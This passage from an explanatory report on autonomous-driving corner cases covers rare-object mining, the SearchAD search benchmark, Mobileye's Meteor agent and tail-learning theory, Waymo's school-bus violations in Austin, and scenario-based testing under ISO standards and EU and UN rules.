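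Labels that change from frame to frame are another useful sign of an error, because an object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle and back. In Tempe, Uber's software changed the woman's label repeatedly within four seconds. A trigger that saved any track with three label changes in two seconds would have caught this. A track that vanishes for a few frames and reappears where expected is also a sign, since the detector probably missed the object in between. Neither sign appears when the error is the same in every frame, as when a shed is always labelled "truck".

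If several cars report an obstruction on the same on-ramp, the server in Tesla's patent can request images from every car that passes, whatever its trigger score. This collects views of the object that the trigger would have missed.

### Labelling with later frames

Stored footage also includes the seconds after each frame, which helps with labelling. A tyre 100 metres ahead may cover only a few pixels, but three seconds later, a car travelling at 30 metres a second is 10 metres away and has a clear view of it. An offline model can identify the tyre in the later frames, track it back through the clip, and label it in the earlier ones. If the car's network labelled the same pixels "road" with a score of 0.98, comparing the two labels reveals a confident error.

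According to Patsnap's *Patent drafting analysis of Tesla's ground truth generation for autonomous driving ML*, a Tesla patent describes a system that works out the correct answer from a group of frames and then trains a network to give that answer from one of them. In 2021, Tesla's offline labelling also used radar data, networks too large to run in a car, and people who checked and corrected the results. *Technically Speaking Offline Perception*, by the driverless car developer Motional, adds that larger offline networks can be better at recognising new types of vehicle.

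Prediction errors are easier to find this way because the recording shows what happened next. If the software predicts that a towed pickup will leave the lane within two seconds, and the recording shows it still in the lane, the error is the distance between its predicted and recorded positions. Measuring it requires no person or class label. Someone still has to sort the results, because a driver who unexpectedly changes their mind produces the same kind of error.

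Offline models can make the same mistakes as the model in the car, though. If neither has a class for bears, seeing the bear up close doesn't produce the right label. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a Waymo paper (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), measured a milder form of the problem. People labelled 10% of a lidar dataset and an offline model labelled the rest. A detector trained on this mixture did as well on ordinary vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels, with an average precision of about 90%. On vehicles longer than 7 metres, it reached a little over 40%, compared with 60% for the detector trained on human labels. Offline labels were therefore least reliable for the objects a search for corner cases is meant to find.

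### Rare objects and hard objects

Jiang and colleagues also studied which objects people should label. They distinguish rare objects, such as a flatbed trailer with an odd shape, from hard ones, such as a car so far away that only a few laser beams hit it. Uncertainty is epistemic for rare objects and aleatoric for hard ones, so more examples help only with the rare ones. Ordinary active learning, in which a model chooses the data people label next, often selects both because both make the model uncertain.

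Their first method uses an ensemble of five detectors. It selects objects on which the detectors' scores disagree, then discards any that are more than 50 metres away or have 200 or fewer lidar points. The remaining objects are mostly close and well measured, so disagreement about them is more likely to come from a lack of training data.

Their second method measures rareness directly, without using the confidence score. The software takes the detector's features for each object and estimates how densely the training data cover that part of the feature space. It does this with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes the data into a simple bell curve and keeps track of how much it stretched each region. For an object with features x, the score is

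rareness = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the estimated density. If the features of one object are a hundred times less common than those of another, its score is higher by log 100, about 4.6 with natural logarithms.

The researchers tested the methods on Waymo's public dataset, choosing 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those available, for people to label. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare objects.

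| How the tracks were chosen | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.72% |
| Ensemble disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.61% |
| Rareness | 30.60% |
| Rareness, hard objects removed | 31.86% |

With the same labelling budget, random selection would give about 33 large vehicles and the last method about 404. On its own, removing hard objects nearly doubled the ensemble's share.

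The researchers also used the correct labels to choose the objects on which the detector did worst. After retraining on these, the detector had an average precision of 34.1% on large vehicles, compared with 35.5% using randomly chosen tracks and 48.3% using tracks chosen by rareness. The known errors were mostly hard cases that extra data couldn't fix. The takeover and sensor signals may have the same problem, because they also collect errors without showing whether more data would help.

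Size is a convenient stand-in for rareness, but some large objects, such as fire engines, are fairly familiar, and some rare ones, such as pedestrians in Halloween costumes, are not large. The method also starts from the detector's boxes, so it never scores an object that the detector missed. The objects it rated rarest included a loading ramp, a motorcycle under a trailer, and some ordinary objects that people had mislabelled.

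### SearchAD: searching for rare things by name

After a trigger or a crash has revealed a problem, engineers need more examples of it. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, April 2026) tests how well software can find them. It combines 423,798 frames from 11 public driving datasets, and people checked every frame for 90 rare categories, including animals, firefighters, wheelchairs, rollators, open car boots and people with sticks or crutches.

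The check took eight months, and the annotators drew more than 513,000 boxes. They spent more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total. At ten frames a second, the images would make less than 12 hours of footage from one camera.

This effort avoids a bias in earlier collections of rare objects. The CODA researchers, for example, first used software to select promising scenes, which makes rare objects more common in the dataset than on the road and can exclude objects the software fails to detect. In SearchAD, 30 of the 90 classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation frames, or fewer than one frame in 1,300, and some appear in fewer than 50.

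Most of the tested methods turn each image into one or more lists of numbers, do the same for a query such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", and rank the images by how closely the lists match. The main measure is mean average precision. For one class,

average precision = (sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant image) / (number of relevant images)

Suppose three images show a cat, and the search ranks them first, fourth and tenth. The precision is 1/1 at the first of these images, 2/4 at the second and 3/10 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6. The final score is the mean over all 90 classes. Unlike a detector's average precision, it does not take into account where the object is in the image.

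| Method | Text query | Five example images as query |
|---|---|---|
| NARADIO, untuned | 14.27% | 8.31% |
| BLIP2, untuned | 9.14% | 7.95% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD | 12.06% | 11.13% |
| Grounding DINO, untuned | 5.25% | 7.62% |

A search in which every seventh result is correct would score 14.3%, and would be quite usable for reviewers who can reject a wrong image in seconds. But 14.3% is an average, and scores vary widely between classes. With a text query, NARADIO scored 59.1% on traffic cones, 16.6% on people with sticks or crutches and 0.14% on cats. For the rarest classes, the score can also depend on a single image.

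NARADIO probably does best because it compares the query with small patches of a large image. Most of the others compress the whole image into one list of numbers, on which a tyre in one corner has little effect. BLIP2 also shrinks each image to 224 pixels across, so an object 28 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image ends up about three pixels wide. Embacher and colleagues found that BLIP2 scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. Small objects such as debris are among those a car most needs to detect early.

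The wrong results were often close in meaning to the query. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for open bonnets returned cars with open boots and doors, and a search for fog returned images taken through a dirty windscreen. For the query "cow", all eight text-based methods returned at least one road sign with a picture of a cow in their top five results.

Fine-tuning raised BLIP2's score with a text query by about three points, without any attempt to optimise the settings. Since the training images covered all 90 test classes, the gain doesn't show how the method would do on a class that nobody had labelled. Grounding DINO, which had done well at drawing boxes around street obstacles, needed more than 20 hours to search the test images, while BLIP2, which can process the images in advance, took under six seconds.

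### Meteor: automating the question

Even a perfect search engine would need someone to decide what to search for, a step that Karpathy considered very difficult. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, claims to have automated this step with Meteor, a software agent built around a vision-language model. The company's own account, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, May 2026), gives no measured results, and no independent test of Meteor appears to exist.

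Meteor searches an index of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words and scores properties such as visibility and rarity. The index also stores numerical summaries of whole clips, single frames and individual objects. Meteor can therefore combine a text search with filters, such as one for night scenes with a rarity score above 6.

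The process starts with a failure of the current driving model on its training set. Meteor proposes a cause, which in the published example is that the model ranks pedestrians too low when their head or legs are hidden. It then writes search queries to find more such cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It ranks the results, chooses the most informative ones, and runs the driving model on them. If the model's error on this set is significantly worse than its average error, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training.

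The test for recurrence is meant to filter out one-off failures and wrong labels. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives the aim as finding repeatable weaknesses, not "black swan" events. In its example, the car had missed hazards on the road, and Meteor proposed that the model did badly on small, low objects that blend into the road surface.

Comparing the error with the average doesn't separate rare cases from hard ones, so it may not be enough. Pedestrians with hidden legs are harder for any detector, so a search for them will return images with above-average error even if the training data contain many such pedestrians. Meteor would then send more hard examples to training, the strategy that failed in Waymo's experiment. A fairer test would compare the model's error with that of people or a stronger offline model on the same images.

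The account also defines a recurring error as one that the agent can name. An error caused by an odd pattern of pixels with no simple description would therefore not count, however often it happened. Meteor's searches may also miss small objects, as the methods in SearchAD did, although Meteor's separate index of objects should help. When Embacher and colleagues ran BLIP2 on proposed regions as well as whole images, its score with example images rose from 7.95% to 12.46%.

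Finally, a failure can look like a one-off because the database contains only one example of it. If Mobileye's cars have filmed only one overturned lorry, searching for others can't confirm the weakness. To get more examples, Mobileye generates synthetic videos of such scenes, so the result depends on how realistic the generated lorries are.

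## What training on rare cases achieves

Engineers collect or generate clips of a rare case, add them to the training data and retrain the network. This can fix that case, but it is a slow way to remove errors in general, because the remaining errors come from increasingly rare cases.

### Why errors fall slowly

A network's error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples T:

error ∝ T^(−α)

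If α is 1, ten times as much data cuts the error to a tenth, but if α is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found curves of this shape in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Better models lowered the error but did not appear to change the exponent α.

Loss, the error measure used in training, falls as a power of the amount of data, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye put the exponent for large networks at about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Even if the starting dataset were a single frame, a million cars each recording for an hour a day would need nearly 10²⁷ years to collect that much.

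In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) derive such exponents from a small model of training. If a rare kind of scene makes up a share p of the data, the network sees it about pT times in T training steps. Each time, the update pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal is pT.

Common scenes add noise, because many have more than one right answer. A driver can pass a parked van or wait behind it, and if recordings show each choice half the time, such scenes push the weights back and forth at random. These pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √T. In a network whose inputs have d dimensions, about 1/√d of each push falls on the weight that matters for the rare scene. This gives

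signal / noise = pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the scene once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly 1/(dp²) steps. With d = 1,000, a scene that makes up one example in a million takes a billion steps to learn and appears 1,000 times during them. A scene ten times rarer takes 100 billion steps and appears 10,000 times.

Now rank the scenes from most to least common and suppose that frequency falls with rank i as i^(−β). If the network has learned every scene down to rank i, the remaining error is the combined share of all the rarer ones, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Putting this into the formula for the number of steps gives

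α = (β − 1) / (2β)

A smaller β means a heavier tail and slower learning. The table compares this exponent with a simpler one, (β − 1)/β, which applies if a network needs to see each scene only a fixed number of times and noise has no effect.

| β | Exponent with noise | Data to halve the error | Exponent from rarity alone | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 0.50 | 4 times |
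| 1.5 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 1,024 times | 0.20 | 32 times |

At β = 1.25, a 10,000-fold improvement would still require 10²⁰ times as much data because of rarity alone. If the tail is that heavy, Mobileye's practical conclusion that nobody can collect enough data by driving more holds without the noise argument.

### Does the proof hold up?

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer that trains on one example at a time. Nine examples in ten belong to a single common type whose label is a coin flip. The rest are rare examples, each with a fixed label that can be chosen at random, so learning one doesn't help the network learn the others. On roads, learning one rare case can help with another. For example, a network that has learned to avoid a sofa probably needs fewer examples to learn to avoid a mattress.

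The noise estimate also has a gap, because it assumes that common examples keep disturbing the weights that handle rare ones. In the solution Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units for rare examples are off whenever the input is a common example, and a ReLU unit that is off receives no update. The noise should therefore matter only until the network gets close to that solution.

They describe the result as an information-theoretic limit, but in their own model it seems to be a limit of the training method. Each rare example always has the same label, so a program that stored every example it saw would need to see each one only once.

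The value of 1.25 for β was not measured from driving data either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that it gives an exponent of 0.1, in line with what they report for large networks, but a different β would give a different exponent. Their exponent for language models, less than 0.1, also depends on how the curve is fitted. Some loss remains however much data a model gets, and subtracting that loss before fitting gives a larger exponent.

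Independent theory supports the effect of rarity more clearly than the effect of noise. *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) models images and language as parts combined by rules, some much rarer than others. When the frequencies of the rules follow a power law with exponent a, the error falls with exponent a/(1 + a). There are two common ways to define a. If frequency falls as rank to the power −(1 + a), then a = β − 1 and the error exponent is (β − 1)/β, the exponent from rarity alone. If frequency falls as rank to the power −a, a value of 1.25 gives an error exponent of 0.56. Under both definitions, learning is faster than Mobileye predicts.

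*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) likewise attributes the main difficulty to a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases rather than to noisy labels. This disagreement matters in practice because clearer training signals on ordinary driving would also help with rare scenes if noise is the problem. If scarcity is the problem, developers need more rare examples or a network that generalises better from the few it has.

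Mobileye's argument about noise, even if correct, applies better to planners than to detectors. A planner that imitates human drivers is trained on one choice in situations where several were acceptable, whereas people who label a truck in an image mostly agree. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves recommend training on object labels alongside driving decisions because the labels are less ambiguous.

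### Giving rare cases more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, which is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where pₛ is the share of scenario s in the data and Lₛ is the network's average loss on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcycle rider who lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this scenario makes up one clip in 100,000 and has a loss of 4, while the average loss on everything else is 0.01. The rider adds 0.00004 to an average of about 0.01. Fixing the error completely would improve the training objective by only 0.4%, although the car might run over every fallen rider it met.

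One remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each pₛLₛ by a weight wₛ. A weight of 1,000 makes the rider count as much as if the scenario made up one clip in 100. Oversampling has the same average effect, but it shows the network the clips 1,000 times as often instead of multiplying their loss. It usually makes training steadier because it replaces an occasional huge update with many small ones. By Mobileye's formula, making a scene ten times as frequent cuts the steps needed to learn it a hundredfold, assuming the added examples are new. If the developer repeats the same 20 clips, the network may memorise the 20 riders.

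Oversampling also changes the meaning of the confidence score. Suppose one image region in 1,000 contains a loose tyre, and the developer raises this to one in two for training. In the training data, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the region contains a tyre. On the road, those odds are about 999 times lower, or 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Developers can correct the scores with the same arithmetic, but this pushes many real tyres back below the detection threshold.

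Boosting, an older method, concentrates training on the examples with the worst errors. One mislabelled image can then take over, because the network's "error" on it never goes away. Mobileye's alternative, scenario boosting, looks for the worst scenario instead of the worst example:

minimise over θ the maximum over s of (average loss of network θ on variations of s)

Here θ is the network's weights, and s is a scenario that a person or system can name, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". If one clip in 200 has a false label and a loss of 9, and the others each have a loss of 0.02, the scenario's average loss is 0.065, so it wouldn't be chosen ahead of the fallen-rider scenario. Mobileye's Meteor agent proposes the scenarios, and ordinary training then reduces the loss on them.

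The maximum ignores how often a scenario occurs, so an error that one car would make once in a century can take priority over a slightly smaller one that happens every day. It also ignores harm, except as far as the loss reflects it. Like Meteor's test for recurring errors, it doesn't separate rare scenes from hard ones, so training may keep returning to a pedestrian in thick fog whether or not that helps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't describe a rule for setting aside scenarios that more training can't improve.

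### Gains on rare classes

In the lidar experiment by Jiang and colleagues at Waymo, described earlier, labelling tracks chosen for rareness instead of random ones raised average precision on long vehicles by nearly 13 points. But even with human labels for everything, average precision on long vehicles stayed about 30 points lower than on ordinary ones.

Some of this gap may arise because lidar often hits only one end of a long vehicle, which makes the other end hard to locate. More examples would not fix that. The figures are from 2022 and cover a single kind of object that is fairly common for a rare one, so they don't show what happens to a class with 20 examples.

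Training on one kind of rare object can make a detector worse at another. For example, the detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained to recognise unknown objects became less accurate on bicycles and trailers. The gain on unknown objects alone would not show this loss.

### Generated scenes

When real clips run out, developers can generate synthetic ones. A generator can show the same overturned lorry at night, in rain and in snow, and most of the labelling is saved because the developer already knows what the object is. These variations are not independent examples, though, so a thousand videos of one lorry in different weather teach a network about weather but little about how other overturned lorries look.

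The best evidence that generated images can help also comes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose detector found far more obstacles after training on generated ones. The test images were real, which matters because a network can learn the generator's visual quirks and then do very well on other images from the same generator. But the study used only single images of stationary objects. Simulating a mattress sliding off a roof rack also requires plausible motion and, for a car with lidar, simulated laser returns that match the video.

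Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present sample videos of rare scenes from Mobileye's generator but give no figures for the driving model's performance before and after training on them. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things, but bets it won't be enough, because a generator is limited by the statistics of its own training data.

A driving model can also generate video as part of its own training. *UniUGP* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a model that predicts the next stretch of video as well as the car's path. Video prediction needs no labels, because the recording shows what happened next. The developers say they can switch off the video generator in the car to save computation without harming the rest of the model.

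### Driving models that reason in words

UniUGP also writes out its reasoning before it drives. It combines a vision-language model, which describes the scene and explains what the car should do, with a planner that outputs the path. Like the vision-language models discussed earlier, it is meant to use general knowledge to handle situations missing from driving data.

ByteDance trained it in four stages on 64 graphics processors. The language part first learned from collections of rare obstacles, accidents and other difficult scenes. The planner and video generator then learned from ordinary driving. In the third stage, the language part learned to explain decisions. In the last stage, all the parts trained together on 10% first-stage, 40% second-stage and 50% third-stage data.

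ByteDance created the explanations in the training data by giving another vision-language model the path the car went on to take, prompting it to write a chain of reasoning that led there, and having people correct the result. A model trained on such text learns to produce a plausible reason for a path, but that reason may not be what produced the path. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will handle a similar scene. The language part also received images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so it can miss small, distant objects, as the image searches in SearchAD did.

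ByteDance claims that its driving model generalises better to long-tail scenes than earlier models do. The evidence comes from the company's own experiments on public datasets, several of which it also used to build its training data. An independent test would need scenes that were not used to train either the driving model or its pretrained parts.

New collections may make such tests easier, but "long tail" means very different things in different collections. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, announced Motional's set of 20,000 clips with 247,000 annotations about objects, decisions and what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The clips total 105 hours, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving, or about 38 seconds per hour. According to *UniUGP*, Waymo's long-tail set contains events that make up less than 0.003%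 of daily driving, or at most about a tenth of a second per hour. Motional's set includes sudden cut-ins and construction zones, which are routine by Waymo's standard. A good score on Motional's set is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle the much rarer events in Waymo's.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

Extra data can make a network more confident without making it right. Jutta Treviranus, a specialist in inclusive design, told a workshop of the web standards body W3C that in 2015 she had tested models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have driven on and hit the friend. The developers told Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models would still have run her friend over,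 but "with greater confidence".

She has named neither the models nor their scores in these accounts, and the details vary a little, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. D2L's *Is Bias Baked Into AI?*, a company blog post that quotes her, describes six models that direct traffic at intersections instead of guiding vehicles, and someone pushing the wheelchair.

The mechanism she suggests is plausible, however. Nearly everyone in a wheelchair moves forward, so more data about wheelchairs is mostly more evidence that they move forward. A simple estimator that has seen ten wheelchairs, all moving forward, might give a 92% chance that the next one will too. After 1,000, it would give 99.9%. The developers had added data about wheelchair users in general, but the rare case was a wheelchair user who moved differently. The Tempe crash was somewhat similar, because Uber's software expected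 the woman to move along the lane as bicycles usually do, regardless of her measured movement.

Under scenario boosting, the scenario "person in a wheelchair" would be too broad to expose the problem, because its average loss would be low. Someone would have to define "wheelchair moving backwards" as a separate scenario.

### School buses in Austin

A better documented case began in autumn 2025, when Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. By November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. That month Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Waymo kept driving at those times, but worked with the district to record the buses' light patterns in various conditions, according to a company statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned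 after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company also claimed "material improvement" from a November software update.

The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman cites a *Wired* article of 29 March 2026 as evidence that retraining on a corner case can fail. According to the article's headline, the district's attempt to help train the cars did not work.

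A lack of data may never have been the problem. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo blamed a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and the car moved off to clear the road. Training on images of flashing lights would not correct this, because the car had already stopped for the bus. Waymo's remedy, which it finished installing on 17 November, gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

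Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that this doesn't match the videos. Many show a car that never visibly stopped or slowed, and the cars that did stop and then set off were generally not making room for the bus. Some of these cars may not have recognised the bus or its signals, and more training images could help in those cases.

The violation of 12 January 2026 had another cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The request was appropriate, though better training could have made it unnecessary. The immediate error was the assistant's, and was of a kind Koopman had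 listed among the limits of remote help.

Waymo may have improved since. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the 2025 fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replies in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Still, if the record holds, "it didn't work" was true in March but became less true afterwards.

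### Koopman's conjecture

Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes corner cases harder to fix. He says it produces sophisticated driving with less initial engineering, but once the system has learned a bad habit, working out which training data will remove it can be laborious. In a system with separately built parts, an engineer can often find the faulty part and change it. When one training process adjusts everything, training on new clips of school buses also shifts weights that the car uses for ambulances and parked vans, and may not remove the habit.

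He offers this as speculation, and the school bus problems are ambiguous evidence for it. They began soon after a major software change and outlasted the first repair. But Waymo's filing doesn't mention end-to-end training, and the remedy it describes is a changed priority, which sounds closer to the targeted repairs that Koopman thinks end-to-end systems make difficult. A direct test would train an end-to-end system and a modular one on the same rare clips, count how many clips each needed before it behaved correctly, and record what else got worse. Koopman doesn't cite such a test.

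## Testing by scenario

After retraining, developers need to know whether the new software handles the rare case, which might not recur on public roads for months. Scenario-based testing stages the case in a simulator, on a test track or on a chosen road. A scenario is a described sequence of road events, with parameters such as speeds and distances. It becomes a test case once engineers add pass/fail criteria. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes this distinction between scenarios and test cases from the SOTIF standard.

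### One cut-in at three levels

Engineers commonly use the three levels of detail defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words. For example, an automated car on a motorway is catching up with a slower car towing a wide trailer in the next lane, and the towing car pulls out in front of it. A logical scenario expresses the situation as parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has one value from each range. The numbers below are invented.

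| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the towing car | 60 to 100 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap to the back of the trailer at the cut-in | 3 to 60 m | 10 m |
| Sideways speed of the towing car | 0.3 to 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Width of the trailer | 1.8 to 2.55 m | 2.5 m |
| Length of the trailer and its drawbar | 3 to 8 m | 8 m |

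Only a concrete scenario can run as a test. Ten values for each of the six parameters give a million concrete scenarios, and continuous ranges give infinitely many. Even fixing all six values doesn't determine exactly how a vehicle moves, because one driver may drift across the line at a steady 0.8 metres a second while another hesitates and then swerves. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix only the parameter values from those that fix the whole trajectory.

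The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, provide a pass criterion for cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the strongest braking (6 metres per second squared if the passengers wear seat belts), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full strength. The first term is the braking distance, v²/(2β), divided by v. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres a second, the limit is 0.71 seconds. The trailer in the table is 10 metres away, or 1.8 seconds, so the automated car has to avoid it. A gap of 3 metres would leave 0.54 seconds, and the rules accept that a collision may then be unavoidable. They also excuse the car if the other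 vehicle was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

### Where scenarios come from

Recorded driving is one source of test scenarios. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers analyse a test drive, pick out concrete scenarios and assign each to a logical scenario, creating a new logical scenario if none fits. After recording thousands of cut-ins, they know how often each gap and speed occurs.

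Recordings often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They modelled drivers as people who choose sensibly but within limits, and used the model to estimate how likely rare events are and to generate new ones. Rare cases can also be lost if perception software extracts the scenarios from the recordings. For example, if the software misses a trailer towed by a car changing lanes, the database will record an ordinary lane change.

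Crash records show which situations hurt people, and the EU rules list accident research among the evidence that manufacturers can use to justify their parameter values. But most recorded crashes involve human drivers, who get tired or look at their phones, so the records contain few of the mistakes that only software makes, such as resetting a pedestrian's predicted path each time the system reclassifies her.

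Experts can also write scenarios without data. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM) drew up a list of functional scenarios partly by brainstorming and partly from the highway code (DGITM, 2025). Its earlier guide, *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), recommends including other people's unsafe behaviour, such as driving the wrong way, where it is reasonably foreseeable. The guide adds that this doesn't oblige the car to avoid every resulting collision.

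The EU rules contain an example of such expert analysis, a table of objects and the things they might do. It lists cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and shopping carts. Debris appears only as something lying still in the lane, so the table omits a mattress sliding off a roof rack. It also omits trailers, people lying in the road and people holding stop signs. The table is only an example, and manufacturers have to add other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, with parameter values that may go beyond those already recorded, but they can add only the situations that somebody foresees.

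When there are too many scenarios to test them all, engineers have to choose among them. ISO 34505, which BSI published in Britain as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), covers this step. According to BSI, its criteria include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the chosen set covers the system's requirements and operating domain. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study, compares expert selection to choosing the situations for a learner's driving test. It does not settle what to do about corner cases, whose frequency nobody can measure well.

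### Two ISO standards

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts all the scenarios a car might meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles it, and tests confirm this | Developers know that the car may cause harm here |
| **Unknown** | A surprise that the car would handle | A surprise that could cause a crash |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers shrink the known one by fixing the software or by restricting where the car may drive. They have to discover what is in the unknown one before they can shrink it. The towed pickup in Phoenix was an unknown hazard until two Waymo cars hit it. Waymo's update was then meant to move it from the known hazardous area to the known harmless one.

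ISO 34502, from 2022, gives a method for testing by scenario, mainly on motorways. It divides what can disturb the driving task into disturbances of perception, traffic and vehicle control. In the trailer example, the cut-in is a traffic disturbance, low sun behind the trailer disturbs perception, and a wet road disturbs control. This distinction matters for confident errors, because a list of only what other road users do would leave out the sun. But the standard can't list the objects that a particular network will mislabel.

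### What the newest rules require

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July as the expected date for them to enter into force. The rules consist of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties.

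The rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars once they are in use. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

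This approach suits corner cases in one respect, since a fixed list of tests would invite manufacturers to train for it. But it leaves most of the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer, and assessors who pick only from the scenarios in the safety case will confirm what the manufacturer already knew. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal by SAE, an engineering standards body, that would let the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission separately suggested that assessors choose their confirmatory tests based on the system's operating domain and the claims in its safety case, and that some of these tests could be virtual.

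The EU's own rules are more specific, listing lane changes, turns, motorway entries and exits, toll stations and crossing pedestrians as well as cut-ins. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers may use simulation, but approval also requires a minimum set of physical tests that the authority conducts or witnesses.

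The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a March 2026 amendment, lifts the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for cars that park themselves. It also adds scenarios for parking areas. In one, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" on the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The test is therefore partly circular as a way to find missed objects, because it uses something the detector can already find. However, the car must also avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, and the authority can demand further tests.

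The United States is at an earlier stage. In January, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically feasible and compatible with US safety standards (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). As a party to one of the two treaties, the US is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, but it can decline by giving written notice of the reason. NHTSA has also studied how 81 existing safety standards apply to vehicles with automated driving (*Technical Translation Research*, 2025). Those standards concern the vehicle, so the study didn't test whether software detects a trailer.

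### A perfect list of objects

Many simulators give the planner a perfect list of objects. The simulator already stores the trailer's exact position, size and label, so it passes them on without producing an image. This takes little enough compute to run millions of tests, but it leaves out the detector.

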